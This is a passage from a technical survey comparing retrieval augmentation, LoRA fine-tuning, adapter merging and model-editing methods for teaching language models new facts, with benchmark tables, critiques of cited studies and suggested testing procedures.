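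This is partly due to the model's attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the place where the next word is predicted. With the extra sentence in front, some heads shift part of their attention from the question to that sentence. They then pass on less of the information that supports "Berlin" and make words like "computers" more probable. When Kukreja and colleagues stopped about ten such heads in each model from reading the added text, the models recovered 57 percent of the accuracy they had lost on four tasks.

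The table also helps explain how the news experiment and WikiBigEdit can both be right. Like the sentence about France, the short entries that the search returns for a WikiBigEdit locality question don't contain the answer but show what sort of answer to give. With such entries, Llama-2-7b's locality score rose from 48.6 to 56.3 percent. The control questions in the news experiment came with long texts on other subjects, and their answer options were already fixed, so the model had little to learn from examples. The rise on WikiBigEdit may also hide lost answers, since nobody reported them separately.

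Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, first asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions without any passages and noted which it got right. When the prompt included vector search results, 51 percent of those answers became wrong. Even when the first passage contained the correct answer, 42 percent did. These figures are probably too high, because Pandey scored by exact match and compressed the model's weights to 4 bits, but they still suggest that retrieval can make a model miss questions it could otherwise answer.

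The harm also depends on the task. In *URAG* (2026), adding ten random documents to the ten retrieved ones clearly lowered accuracy on two question sets but did not affect a third, which the models already answered well.

### Adding several adapters at once

Merging permanently changes the weights, so its damage affects every later question. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) measured the loss of general skills when they added four public adapters, for mathematics, programming, general language tasks and medicine, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The next table gives accuracy in percent. MATH-500 is a set of harder mathematics problems.

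| | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 70.7 | 62.8 | 15.4 |
| All four at full strength | 60.3 | 44.5 | 14.2 |
| All four at half strength | 70.5 | 56.1 | 17.0 |
| All four at 0.3 strength | 67.5 | 59.8 | 17.4 |
| TIES | 71.2 | 54.3 | 17.2 |
| DARE | 62.2 | 45.7 | 14.4 |

Merging at full strength (naive merging) lowered scores by 10.5 points on GSM8K and 18.3 on HumanEval. Merging at half strength nearly eliminated the GSM8K loss, and a repeat on Mistral-7B-Instruct with two adapters gave similar GSM8K results (49.8 percent for the unmodified model, 44.7 at full strength, 49.2 at half). HumanEval still fell by 6.7 points at half strength, or 11 of its 164 problems, but each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the true loss could be much smaller or larger. DARE did little better than naive merging, as expected, because it doesn't alter the average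 size of each weight change.

The merged model's lower GSM8K score may come mainly from faults in the individual adapters rather than from clashes between them. When the adapters were tested one at a time, the mathematics adapter changed the score by −4.7 points, the general one by −5.3, the programming one by −2.2 and the medical one by +1.6. These changes add up to −10.6, almost exactly the loss from the full merge, though the match may be partly luck, given the uncertainty in each figure. Testing each adapter before merging would have revealed the individual losses.

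These adapters were trained on skills, and hardly any of them improved the model at the adapter's own subject, so halving their merge weight lost little. Halving the weight of an adapter full of new facts could lose more. The experiment therefore supports using a smaller merge weight to protect old skills, but it doesn't show that the model would retain new facts. Harmon and colleagues, who studied training on broad skills, found that merging did not reliably reduce forgetting.

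Faulty adapters can make merging look far more damaging than it is. Aharon and colleagues found that an adapter offered for Llama-3.1 had been built on Llama-3, so its changes didn't fit the weights they were added to. Another adapter's changes were so close to zero that they had no effect. When these two replaced the programming and medical adapters, merging lowered the GSM8K score by 21.7 points, compared with 9.2 points for the four sound adapters in the same series of runs. The adapter built on Llama-3 caused nearly all of the difference.

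Two quick checks would have caught both. The first compares the base model named in the adapter's configuration file with the model in use. The second computes the size of the change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and rejects adapters for which it is below 1. Of 80 adapters found by searching a public site, only 6 passed both checks for the model in use. Most of the others were listed with a different base model and may work well with it.

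People who train their own adapters can make the same mistake. In batch-by-batch merging, the adapter for the fourth batch is trained for a model that already has the first three adapters merged into it, so adding it to the original downloaded model would create a similar mismatch.

### Safeguards

Mixing known facts into the training data is the best-supported way to limit this damage. Given the results on Llama-3.1-8B, one known fact for each new one is a sensible starting ratio. The experimenter can find known facts by asking the model a large set of questions before training and keeping those it answers correctly under several prompts. The mixture should also include facts from earlier batches. Some known facts must be kept out of training and used as test questions, because a test on the training facts would only show that the model remembers what it was just trained on.

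General skills benefit from similar practice. Cho and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge opinions in Chinese texts, and its accuracy on four unrelated tasks fell by 4.3 points. When the training data also included examples from four other kinds of task, accuracy rose by 0.9 points and the model learned the new task equally well. Examples from one other task barely helped. The model learned less of the new task when practice examples replaced new ones instead of being added to them. The original model can write the practice examples itself, which is useful because developers rarely release their training data. Cho and colleagues changed all the weights instead of using LoRA, and they didn't teach the models facts.

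A lower learning rate can protect old knowledge without impairing new learning. In the same study, a 1.7-billion-parameter model kept 97 percent of its correct answers at the lowest rate tested and 82 percent at a rate thirty times higher, and it learned the new task slightly better at the lowest rate. At a hundred times the lowest rate, it kept 33 percent and got worse at the new task as well. LoRA needs higher rates than full training, so these figures don't apply to it directly, but a suitable rate can be found the same way, by testing several and recording both new facts learned and old answers lost. The evidence for using a lower rank is weaker, resting mainly on WikiBigEdit's comparison of ranks 4 and 64, where the learning rate may explain the result.

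The next option is a smaller merge weight, which did less harm to arithmetic and programming and gave steadier locality scores on WikiBigEdit. However, it may be too small to replace old facts with new ones.

For retrieval, the obvious precaution is a relevance threshold, so that the program leaves the prompt unchanged if even the closest entry has a low similarity to the question. The experimenter can compute the highest similarity for a few hundred reworded update questions and a few hundred questions about arithmetic, code and other subjects, then choose the value that best separates the two groups. This should stop the program from adding a news report to a question about heat, but it won't reliably stop it from adding an entry about Varnholt's mayor to a question about Elmsee's. There is little direct evidence for selective retrieval. Pandey suggests it but didn't test it, and telling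 a 3-billion-parameter model to use the passages only if they helped made almost no difference. Another option is the separate relevance check that He and colleagues tested, though how much it adds to plain retrieval is unknown.

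## How much the result depends on the model family

The five WikiBigEdit models come from four developers: Meta (both Llama models), Mistral, Google (Gemma) and Salesforce (xGen). A *family* is a series of models that one developer builds to a similar design, such as Llama. The table gives each model's percentage score on update questions, taken from the detailed results of Thede and colleagues. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation across the eight batches.

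| | Before updating | Retrieval augmentation | LoRA fine-tuning | LoRA merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 49.9 ± 2.3 | 96.2 ± 0.6 | 63.1 ± 8.1 | 67.4 ± 3.1 |
| Llama-3-8b | 46.9 ± 3.3 | 99.2 ± 0.2 | 62.8 ± 4.5 | 64.8 ± 2.3 |
| Mistral-7b | 48.8 ± 2.3 | 99.3 ± 0.2 | 29.2 ± 22.7 | 61.8 ± 1.5 |
| Gemma-7b | 40.6 ± 3.3 | 95.1 ± 0.7 | 57.4 ± 5.9 | 60.1 ± 4.6 |
| xGen-7b | 40.8 ± 1.8 | 96.0 ± 0.5 | 51.5 ± 8.1 | 62.4 ± 2.5 |
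| Best minus worst | 9 | 4 | 34 | 7 |

Retrieval ranked first, merging second and fine-tuning last for every model. The ranking was the same on paraphrase and persona questions, so it doesn't depend on Mistral's poor result.

The size of merging's lead over fine-tuning depends on the model. It was 2.0 points for Llama-3, 2.8 for Gemma, 4.3 for Llama-2, 10.9 for xGen and 32.6 for Mistral. The average lead of 10.5 points is therefore a poor guide to what to expect from a new model, and the median of 4.3 is a better one. For Llama-3, Gemma and Llama-2, the lead was so small that a better learning rate might have closed it.

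The untouched models' scores spanned a range of 9 points, which retrieval and merging both narrowed. Retrieval narrowed it partly because its scores were close to 100, which left little room for differences. Fine-tuning widened the range to 34 points, or 12 without Mistral.

### What happened to Mistral

Fine-tuning lowered Mistral's update score from 48.8 to 29.2 percent, even though the model had just trained on those questions. It also lowered the paraphrase score from 47.0 to 25.7, the persona score from 40.5 to 21.9, the two-hop score from 42.2 to 20.3 and the locality score from 48.0 to 21.4. Mistral seems to have lost much of its general ability to answer questions. If it had only failed to learn the new facts, its scores would have stayed near their starting values.

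Leaving Mistral out raises fine-tuning's average update score from 52.8 to 58.7 percent and cuts its average locality loss from 7.3 points to 2.5.

The large deviation around Mistral's average of about 29 percent means that it must have done fairly well on some batches and very badly on others. Scores of about 62 percent in the first four batches and 14 percent in the last four would roughly reproduce both figures, because the later batches are larger and count for more. Other patterns also fit, such as a lower starting score followed by a failure after the fifth batch. A trial on the first batch alone might therefore have missed the problem.

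With merging, Mistral was the steadiest of the five models, with a deviation of 1.5 points, but it also gained the least, 13.0 points compared with 17.5 to 21.6 for the others. Mistral could therefore learn new facts when each batch changed its weights less. This suggests that the full changes were too large for it and that a lower learning rate might have prevented the failure. However, merging probably also started a new adapter for each batch, which could also have helped.

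### Which rank the table uses

The evidence is conflicting on whether the detailed scores come from the rank-4 or the rank-64 run. Mistral's collapse suggests rank 64, because Thede and colleagues mention such a failure only for that setting.

The other four models' scores suggest that the table's results are for rank 4. According to the study, rank 64 also performed poorly on models other than Mistral, yet in the table these models scored 11 to 17 points above their starting levels. The main text uses rank 4 for its fine-tuning results, and the table gives the method the same name. In the text, the average at rank 4 eventually fell to about the untouched models' level, which is easier to explain if Mistral collapsed. With Mistral at 14 percent, the other four would need to average only 53 percent for the overall average to be 45 percent. Without a collapse, all five would have to fall to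 about 45 percent.

The table is therefore somewhat more likely to come from rank 4, which would mean that Mistral failed at both ranks and that a low rank did not prevent the failure. If the table comes from rank 64, it doesn't show how Mistral performed at rank 4. Mistral's scores for each batch at rank 4 would settle the question.

### What the standard deviations measure

The deviations measure how much a model's score varied from batch to batch within one sequence of updates, so they don't show how much the result would change if someone repeated the whole experiment.

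The unmodified models would score the same in every repetition, but their deviations across the eight batches still range from 1.8 to 3.3 points because some batches are harder than others. A fine-tuned model's deviation combines these differences in difficulty with any rise or decline over time. It can't be converted into a margin of error by treating the batches as independent trials, because training on each batch starts from the model produced by the previous one.

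A repeated run would use a different *seed*, the number that determines a program's random choices. For LoRA, these include the starting values of the matrix *A* and usually the order of the training examples. Thede and colleagues report no repeated runs. With merging, for example, Llama-2 scored 2.5 points higher than Llama-3, but a second run might have reversed their order.

With a single run, Mistral's collapse has at least three possible explanations:

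- Something about Mistral's design or original training makes it fragile under this kind of update.
- An unlucky seed led to a failure that most runs would avoid.
- The learning rate was too high for Mistral, though it suited the other models.

More seeds at the same learning rate would test the second explanation, and runs at lower rates would test the third. If Mistral still failed at every rate that let it learn the facts, the first explanation would become more likely. Even then, the study couldn't show whether other Mistral models share the weakness, because Llama is the only family with two models in the comparison.

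The learning rate may well explain apparent differences between model families. The best rate can vary even within a family, as it did among the five Qwen3 models that Back and colleagues tested, so a comparison that uses one rate for every model may mainly measure how well that rate suits each model.

### Results on newer models

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, ran WikiBigEdit on Mistral-7B-v0.3, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their new editing method changes selected feed-forward matrices directly, without a training loop:

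1. Run the model on a group of 100 facts. For each fact, record the hidden state (the list of numbers that enters the matrix) and the gradient, which shows how the output should change to make the correct answer more probable.
2. Rescale these numbers using their average and standard deviation over all facts processed so far.
3. Use the rescaled numbers to calculate *V*, the desired changes to the matrix's outputs.
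4. Find the small change to the weights that comes closest to producing *V*, and add it to the model.

If each row of *H* is the original hidden state for one fact, the last step has an exact solution:

change = (*H*ᵀ*H* + *I*)⁻¹ *H*ᵀ*V*

The identity matrix *I* keeps the change small. The rescaling in the second step adapts to each model's own numbers, which may be why Gu and colleagues could use a step size of 0.000001 for every model. They still chose different matrices for each model, such as those in layers 29 and 30 for Mistral and layers 19 to 26 for Qwen.

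The next table gives update and locality scores in percent. AlphaEdit and RLEdit are two other editing methods. Most runs used about 17,000 facts, apparently those with two-hop questions, and the last row shows results for about 500,000.

| Update / locality | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 39.1 / 41.6 | 24.9 / 38.9 | 31.0 / 34.5 |
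| Fine-tuning | 13.8 / 11.8 | 13.0 / 6.8 | 10.4 / 3.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.0 / 0.0 | 63.2 / 20.2 | 20.3 / 2.2 |
| RLEdit | 57.6 / 28.8 | 75.4 / 37.2 | 2.8 / 0.4 |
| UltraEdit | 76.0 / 46.1 | 79.6 / 48.5 | 73.4 / 45.1 |
| UltraEdit, 500,000 facts | 71.8 / 55.4 | 69.0 / 52.3 | 66.3 / 51.7 |

Llama's starting score of 24.9 is probably a misprint. Its paraphrase score was 35.5, and the other models' update scores were all slightly higher than their paraphrase scores, so the true figure is likely about 36.

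Fine-tuning left all three models far below their starting scores, so Mistral was not a special case here. But this test was much harsher than the one in WikiBigEdit's own study. Training on 100 facts at a time means about 170 rounds instead of eight, and Gu and colleagues tested the models only after the last round, when forgetting had had the longest to build up. Gu and colleagues don't describe the baseline as LoRA or give its learning rate. The result is a warning about many small rounds of training with unsuitable settings, and doesn't show how LoRA would perform on these models if it were tuned well.

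Some of the other editing methods worked on one model and failed on another, so testing on a single model can be misleading. AlphaEdit scored 63 percent on Llama and zero on Mistral, while RLEdit scored 75 percent on Llama and 3 percent on Qwen. But RLEdit scored 84.7 percent with the same Qwen model on ZsRE, so a method that fails on a model in one test can still succeed on it in another. UltraEdit's scores differed by only about 6 points across the three models, with both 17,000 and 500,000 facts.

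This narrow range may partly reflect lenient scoring. Gu and colleagues call their main measure exact match, but they also used a judge model to mark freely written answers on ZsRE. Under this scoring, UltraEdit fell from 90.1 to 52.9 percent on Llama, from 82.0 to 32.7 on Qwen and from 85.3 to 24.5 on Mistral, and the gap between the best and worst model grew from 8 to 28 points. The Mistral model, unlike the other two, had no instruction tuning, so it may have learned some answers but failed to give them in the expected form. AlphaEdit also overtook UltraEdit on Llama under the judge's scoring, with 58.5 percent.

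UltraEdit may nevertheless be better than LoRA merging at adding facts. On Mistral, it raised the update score by 32.6 points over 500,000 facts, and merging raised it by 13.0. Subtracting the rise on locality questions leaves 18.9 points for UltraEdit and 6.3 for merging. The two studies used different versions of Mistral and probably scored answers differently, so only a direct comparison could confirm the advantage. On paraphrases, retrieval with Mistral scored 85.9 percent, well above UltraEdit's 65.6 and merging's 57.2.

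After 17,000 facts, UltraEdit had raised two-hop scores by 5.9 points on Mistral, 9.2 on Llama and 10.7 on Qwen. Locality scores had risen by similar amounts (4.5, 9.6 and 10.6 points respectively), so there is little sign that these models combined facts either.

Gu and colleagues didn't test retrieval or LoRA merging, so their results can't confirm the full ranking on newer models. Retrieval should keep its lead on stored questions, because the model mostly has to copy an answer from the prompt. Merging's advantage over fine-tuning is less certain to hold, because it may depend on the learning rate. A newer study of Qwen3 and Gemma-3, covered in the next section, uses documents instead of single facts.

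Anyone repeating the comparison on a current model also needs newer facts. WikiBigEdit ends in July 2024, so later models may have been trained on many of its answers. Thede and colleagues automated the dataset's construction, so researchers can build new batches from Wikidata snapshots taken after the model's release.

### Testing a model with repeated runs

The following procedure can separate a model's real limits from a bad setting or an unlucky run:

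1. Choose two separate sets of paraphrases, one for selecting the learning rate and one for the final scores. Also choose 1,000 locality questions and use the same ones at every check.
2. Train on the first batch at four learning rates, such as 0.00003, 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001. Do this separately for each model and for each LoRA method, because merging shrinks every change and may work best at a higher rate.
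3. Take the best rate and the next lower one through all the batches, with at least three seeds each. The lower rate is a precaution against failures that appear only later, as Mistral's probably did.
4. After each batch, save the weights and ask the locality questions again. Stop the run if accuracy is more than 5 points below its highest level so far.
5. Report every run, with the worst score beside the mean. If a run stopped early, keep its last score and say which batch it had reached.

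The stop rule uses the highest score so far because learning the form of the answers can raise locality accuracy at first. If accuracy rises from 45 to 55 percent and then falls back to 45, a comparison with the starting score would not show the damage. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 50 percent, the standard error is 1.6 points, so a fall of more than 5 points is unlikely to be due to chance. In the WikiBigEdit results, fine-tuning lowered average locality accuracy by 1 to 4 points on the four models that did not collapse and by 26.5 points on Mistral.

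The total size of the weight change is another possible warning sign. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) traces the decline of edited models partly to the steady growth of the edited matrices. Limiting that growth and stopping each edit earlier let editing methods reach 10,000 edits. The study doesn't concern LoRA, but recording the size of the change after each batch takes almost no computation, and a sudden jump would be a good reason to check the model's answers.

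To keep a working model, the experimenter can return to the last weights saved before the fall and repeat the batch at a third of the learning rate. The comparison should still count the original run as a failure, because leaving it out would make the method look more reliable than it is.

The next table shows invented results for two models after eight batches of fine-tuning. The first five columns give update scores in percent, and the last column gives the largest drop in locality accuracy in any run, in points. These runs continued past the stopping point to show the full effect of a failure.

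| Model and learning rate | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Worst | Locality fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, 0.0001 | 57 | 59 | 58 | 58 | 57 | 2 |
| Model A, 0.0003 | 64 | 62 | 18 | 48 | 18 | 27 |
| Model B, 0.0001 | 55 | 54 | 56 | 55 | 54 | 1 |
| Model B, 0.0003 | 63 | 65 | 64 | 64 | 63 | 3 |

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and only the first seed, the two models would look about equal, at 64 percent for Model A and 63 percent for the other model. With only the third seed, the scores would be 18 and 64 percent, and a researcher might conclude that Model A can't be fine-tuned. The full results show that Model A needs a lower learning rate. With each model at its safer setting, the difference is 6 points, and the ranges of 57 to 59 percent and 63 to 65 percent don't overlap.

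Three seeds are a minimum. If a model fails in a third of all runs, the chance that three runs all succeed is (2/3)³, or about 30 percent. With eight runs, the chance falls to about 4 percent. Rare failures are easy to miss, so the stop rule should stay in place even after successful tests.

The procedure takes about six full training runs for each model and LoRA method, since the four trials on WikiBigEdit's first batch add a fifth of a run. Using a random tenth of every batch would keep all eight rounds and take a tenth of the compute, but it could miss failures that appear only with more facts. Retrieval involves no training, so one run per model is usually enough, plus a second index built with a different seed if the search program divides its vectors at random.

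## Choosing a method and combining them

Retrieval augmentation is the best starting point for most sets of new facts. On WikiBigEdit it scored highest on update questions and their rewordings for all five models, and it lets someone correct one fact without affecting the others. Six questions help to identify the exceptions:

1. Do all the facts fit in the prompt? A hundred question-answer pairs of WikiBigEdit's length take up about 1,400 tokens, so a program can place them all before every question and skip the search.
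2. Must someone be able to delete a fact, or see where an answer came from? Retrieval makes both easy, because each fact is a separate entry that the program can remove or display. The dependable way to remove a fact from an adapter is to train it again without that fact.
3. How often do the facts change? Retrieval suits anything that changes daily or weekly. If the facts change once or twice a year, training a fresh adapter on the whole corrected list is practical. LoRA merging is worth trying when new batches keep arriving and retraining on everything would take too long.
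4. How many facts are there? In a large store of similar entries, a reworded question is more likely to miss the right one, so the program may have to retrieve more of them. With plain fine-tuning on successive batches, accuracy began to decline after about 100,000 updates.
5. How much time and prompt space does each question allow? Two short pairs add about 27 tokens, which rarely matters. Long documents can add thousands, and a compressed copy or an adapter may then save time.
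6. Do questions join facts? Retrieval can look up one fact at a time. With an adapter, the model needs room to write out the intermediate name before it answers.

### 2,000 product facts that change every week

Suppose a shop wants a model to answer questions about 2,000 product facts, such as prices and battery sizes. At 14 tokens each, the list comes to 28,000 tokens, far more than the 4,096 that fit in Llama-2-7b's context window. A newer model could fit the whole list, but it would have to find one line among 2,000 similar ones for every question.

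A retrieval store for these facts is tiny. With 1,024 numbers per vector, it needs:

2,000 × 1,024 × 4 bytes ≈ 8.2 megabytes

At the speeds measured on an M1 processor for a million documents, recomputing all the shop's vectors takes about six seconds, and comparing a question with every entry takes well under a millisecond. So the shop can rebuild the store after every change and use exact search.

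Each entry should include a product number and an attribute, so that a new price replaces the old one. Product names often differ by a single digit, a difference that embedding vectors may not capture, so the search should also match exact words.

Weekly LoRA training would also be feasible. In *DKL*, Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter on a 15,000-word technical book in about seven minutes. Starting from the original model each week would avoid the decline that comes with successive updates. But the shop would have to test every new adapter for lost knowledge, and if it corrected a price on Tuesday, the model would still have the old one until the next training run.

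### 300,000 stable facts without a search index

Suppose a handheld device with no network connection has to answer questions about 300,000 facts that rarely change. It can't run a search index, and the facts total 4.2 million tokens, too many to fit in a prompt.

A device that seems unable to search may well have room for a word index, so this is worth checking first. The vectors, at 768 two-byte numbers each, take up 461 megabytes, and the embedding model needs further space. A word index needs no embedding model, and the text itself is only about 20 megabytes. By comparison, the 7-billion-parameter model that the device must already hold takes up 3.5 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight.

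If searching is impossible, the best option is one LoRA adapter trained on all the facts together. If each answer carries about 20 bits, storing the facts takes 6 million bits, or at least 3 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter. A rank-16 adapter on all linear layers of Llama-2-7B has 40 million parameters, 13 times that minimum, and takes up 80 megabytes.

Ten wordings of every fact make 42 million tokens, and ten epochs make 420 million. LoRA training takes roughly four arithmetic operations per weight and token:

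4 × 7 billion × 420 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

A GPU that sustains 200 trillion operations per second would finish in about 16 hours. Mixing in an equal amount of known material to protect old knowledge would double the time.

WikiBigEdit had more than 300,000 facts, but its models learned them in successive batches, so it doesn't show how well one adapter can learn that many together. Trial runs with 3,000, 30,000 and 100,000 facts, each with the same number of epochs, would show whether the model answers a smaller share of reworded questions correctly as the set grows. If so, the adapter needs a higher rank and a newly tuned learning rate. The experimenter can then merge the finished adapter into the model at a few merge weights and compare how many new facts the model learns and how many old answers it loses at each. Facts that would be dangerous to get wrong, such as drug doses,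 belong in a lookup table, because the model can't show a source for its answer.

### Documents in the prompt, a cache or an adapter

New facts often arrive in long documents, which take a model time to read for each question. *Where Should a Document Live* (Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to avoid this delay on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

One way to store a document is to save the model's *key-value cache*, the vectors it computes for each token it reads so that later tokens can use them. Compaction shortens the cache by calculation, choosing a smaller set of vectors that receives nearly the same attention. Cartridges trains a short cache from scratch. The alternative is to store the document in weights by training a LoRA, small extra layers or the whole model.

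For the trained methods, a larger model wrote questions about each document, and the target model answered them with the document in its prompt. The target model then learned to give the same token probabilities without the document. With this technique, called distillation, LoRA scored an average of 64.6, compared with 60.9 for ordinary training on the answers, so distillation would also be worth trying for the handheld device.

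The tests covered patient records, stories and articles, research papers, company reports and technical support notes. The table shows average scores when the system always received the right document. Both caches were half their original length, and the LoRA adapters had rank 64.

| | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Document in the prompt | 73.6 | 68.9 |
| Compaction | 73.4 | 65.2 |
| Cartridges | 70.6 | 37.3 |
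| LoRA | 64.5 | 50.8 |

Qwen scored 24.9 with the question alone, so LoRA gave 81 percent of the improvement that came from putting the document in the prompt. LoRA fell furthest behind on company reports, which require exact figures, scoring 49.0 against 66.8 with the document in the prompt. Small extra layers scored 62.2 and full fine-tuning scored 59.8.

Compaction is the safest replacement for the full text if mild compression is enough. Its score on company reports fell from 66.4 at half the original length to 19.3 at a twentieth. Cartridges lost much less under compression, but they damaged the model's other skills. Gemma's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 88.7 to 36.1 percent with a cartridge loaded. On Qwen the average loss was 6 percent, and LoRA caused no clear loss at any rank.

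That last result may differ from the ten-point MMLU loss that Pletenev and colleagues measured because the training differed. They trained their adapter on 3,000 unrelated facts at a high learning rate, while each of these adapters learned one document from answers that the model itself had written.

Loading ten cartridges, which are saved caches a twentieth the length of their source text, took 30 to 50 milliseconds, compared with 400 to 800 for reading the full 120,000 tokens. However, the cartridges took up about 890 megabytes, or 0.15 megabytes per stored token. At the same compression, the 300,000 facts for the handheld device would need 31 gigabytes. Cartridges therefore make sense for a few long documents that users ask about often.

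### Merging the adapters of several documents

A search usually returns passages from several documents. Rakotonirina and colleagues compared four rules for merging the LoRA adapters of the retrieved documents on Qwen3-8B. The next table shows the scores with five retrieved passages.

| | Patient records | Stories and articles | Company reports | Technical support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 37.5 | 43.6 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
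| Right document's adapter | 75.3 | 73.7 | 49.0 | 74.3 |
| Merged by averaging | 51.2 | 56.0 | 5.1 | 21.7 |
| Merged by concatenation | 51.0 | 56.0 | 5.0 | 22.1 |
| Merged by TIES | 51.2 | 56.0 | 5.1 | 21.9 |
| Merged by DARE | 50.9 | 56.0 | 5.0 | 22.5 |
| Documents merged, on average | 2.5 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

The four rules scored within about a point of each other on every test. On company reports and technical support, the merged adapters were hardly better than no adapter. Five passages in those tests came from about five different documents, so averaging left each adapter with about a fifth of its strength. On the other two tests, the passages came from only two or three documents, and the merged adapters kept more of the improvement. Those two tests were also multiple-choice, which may have helped.

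Back and colleagues found differences between merge rules when they combined three adapters for research papers. TIES worked best, and DARE did worse than plain averaging. Concatenation at full strength failed completely, but most of the loss disappeared once they scaled the adapters down to match an average, so an effect of scale can look like a difference between rules. Scores also fell steadily as they merged more adapters, from one to five, even with only the right adapters and no search errors.

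With three retrieved passages, a single adapter trained jointly on all the documents scored 40.0 on technical support and 13.0 on company reports, while merging scored 23.5 and 4.9. This supports joint training for the handheld device. Where a search is possible, the retrieved text should stay in the prompt.

### An adapter as a backup for failed searches

An adapter can also supply an answer when the search finds the wrong passage, provided the model relies on the adapter at the right times. Bhushan, Nandwani and colleagues (2025) introduced a training method for this, called PA-RAG, in *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation*. They used LoRA to train Mistral-7B-Instruct on two technical books published after the model's training data ended.

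Each training question appeared with up to five differently worded answers, sometimes beside the right passage and sometimes beside irrelevant ones. A phrase naming the subject came before the question. To protect general skills, the training data also included the original model's answers to questions on other subjects. The table gives percentage accuracy on the first book, with five retrieved passages in the prompt. The last column shows the change, in points, in the average score on four general tests. RAFT is an earlier method that uses one answer per question and doesn't vary its passages.

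| | Search failed | Search succeeded | General skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 56.4 | 94.1 | |
| RAFT | 78.4 | 87.6 | −5.4 |
| PA-RAG | 89.8 | 96.1 | −1.2 |

RAFT made the model worse at using correct passages, but PA-RAG did not. PA-RAG's accuracy after failed searches fell to 78.9 percent when each question had only one answer instead of several varied ones, so varying the answers mattered most.

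Varying the passages also matters. In another run, the training questions on two chapters always came with the right passage, and the model learned to depend on the prompt for that material. When the search later failed on those chapters, the model's answers contained 68.1 percent of the words in the reference answers, compared with 75.0 percent under PA-RAG.

Real users would probably see lower accuracies than these. The first book has about 15,000 words and was turned into 5,122 question-answer pairs, or about one for every three words. The test questions were chosen at random from these pairs, so many of them must closely resemble training questions.

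DKL needs far fewer generated questions. Many models come in a *base* version, trained only to continue text, and an *instruction-tuned* version, trained further to follow requests. Training the second version on plain documents can damage that later training. DKL therefore trains the adapter on the base version and adds its change to the other:

new weights = instruction-tuned weights + *α* × adapter's change

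The merge weight *α* is chosen from between 0.25 and 1 using a validation set. During training, the base model uses the instruction-tuned model's token vectors, which makes the adapter fit better when it is transferred to that model.

*KnItLM*, an earlier version of this work, and DKL both report as their main result a rise from 54.17 to 79.26 percent on questions for which retrieval failed. These figures are for Mistral-7B and one technical book, and they probably overstate the gain, because the two percentages seem to come from different sets of questions. Bhushan and colleagues had filtered vague and incomplete questions out of the test, reducing it from 425 questions to 313. The 79.26 percent corresponds to 107 correct answers out of 135, but no whole number of answers out of 135 gives 54.17 percent. That figure matches 104 out of 192, and the untouched model's other retrieval scores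 also fit the unfiltered set of 425.

The figures for Llama-3.1-8B are all consistent with the filtered set. On that set, DKL raised accuracy after failed searches from 45.9 to 67.4 percent, or from 62 to 91 correct answers out of 135. PA-RAG got 94 right, but without any retrieved passages, DKL answered 72.2 percent of all the questions correctly and PA-RAG 65.8 percent. Training Mistral on the same book took about 7 minutes with DKL and 43 with PA-RAG. DKL left Llama's average on five general tests unchanged. It was much less useful as a backup on long stories and articles, where Mistral's accuracy after failed searches rose only from 14.7 to 21.8 percent.

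Improving the search might help more than either method, because the search failed on 43 percent of the filtered questions. When it succeeded, the unmodified Llama model answered 83.7 percent correctly, while DKL averaged 80.2 percent over all questions.

### When the right text is already in the prompt

*Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tests whether an adapter still adds something when the search has succeeded. The test set has 600 questions about 300 news articles from 2025, all later than the models' training data. A judge model checked whether each response contained the right answer, so short answers had no advantage. With the correct passages supplied, Qwen2.5-7B scored as follows:

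| | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 15.8 |
| Passages as adapters | 20.3 |
| Passages in the prompt | 69.8 |
| Both | 77.2 |

The news adapters alone achieved 8 percent of the improvement that the text gave, compared with 81 percent for LoRA in the tests by Rakotonirina and colleagues. The amount of training probably explains most of this difference. The news adapters had rank 2 and were trained for one pass over a rewritten passage and three question-answer pairs. Those in the other tests had rank 64 and were trained for several passes over 40,000 examples per test set.

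More surprisingly, the adapters raised the score by 7 points even when the prompt already contained the answer. They may have reinforced the facts or taught the model to extract answers from a text. To separate these explanations, the researchers trained one general adapter on 400 examples from many documents and tested it on multi-hop questions with the right passages in the prompt.

| Model and question set | Text only | With general adapter | With documents' adapters |
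|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 39.3 | 45.7 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, HotpotQA | 63.7 | 63.7 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 28.3 | 47.3 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, HotpotQA | 53.7 | 63.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 57.0 | 54.3 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 67.3 | 73.0 | 80.7 |

Averaged over the six rows, the general adapter provides about two thirds of the gain, and in one row it does better than the documents' own adapters. This counts against the researchers' conclusion that the gains come mainly from knowledge of the documents. The conclusion is better supported for the 7-billion-parameter model, where the general adapter provides only 15 percent of the gain. In a separate test, adapters still helped when both the adapters and the prompt text came from irrelevant documents, which knowledge of the right document can't explain.

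The benefit also varies between benchmarks. When Back and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B full stories from NarrativeQA, adding three merged adapters raised its word-overlap score from 33.8 to 38.8. On QuALITY's multiple-choice questions, adding them lowered accuracy from 70.2 to 69.2 percent, and adding a single adapter lowered it to 64.1 percent.

### Reading or remembering

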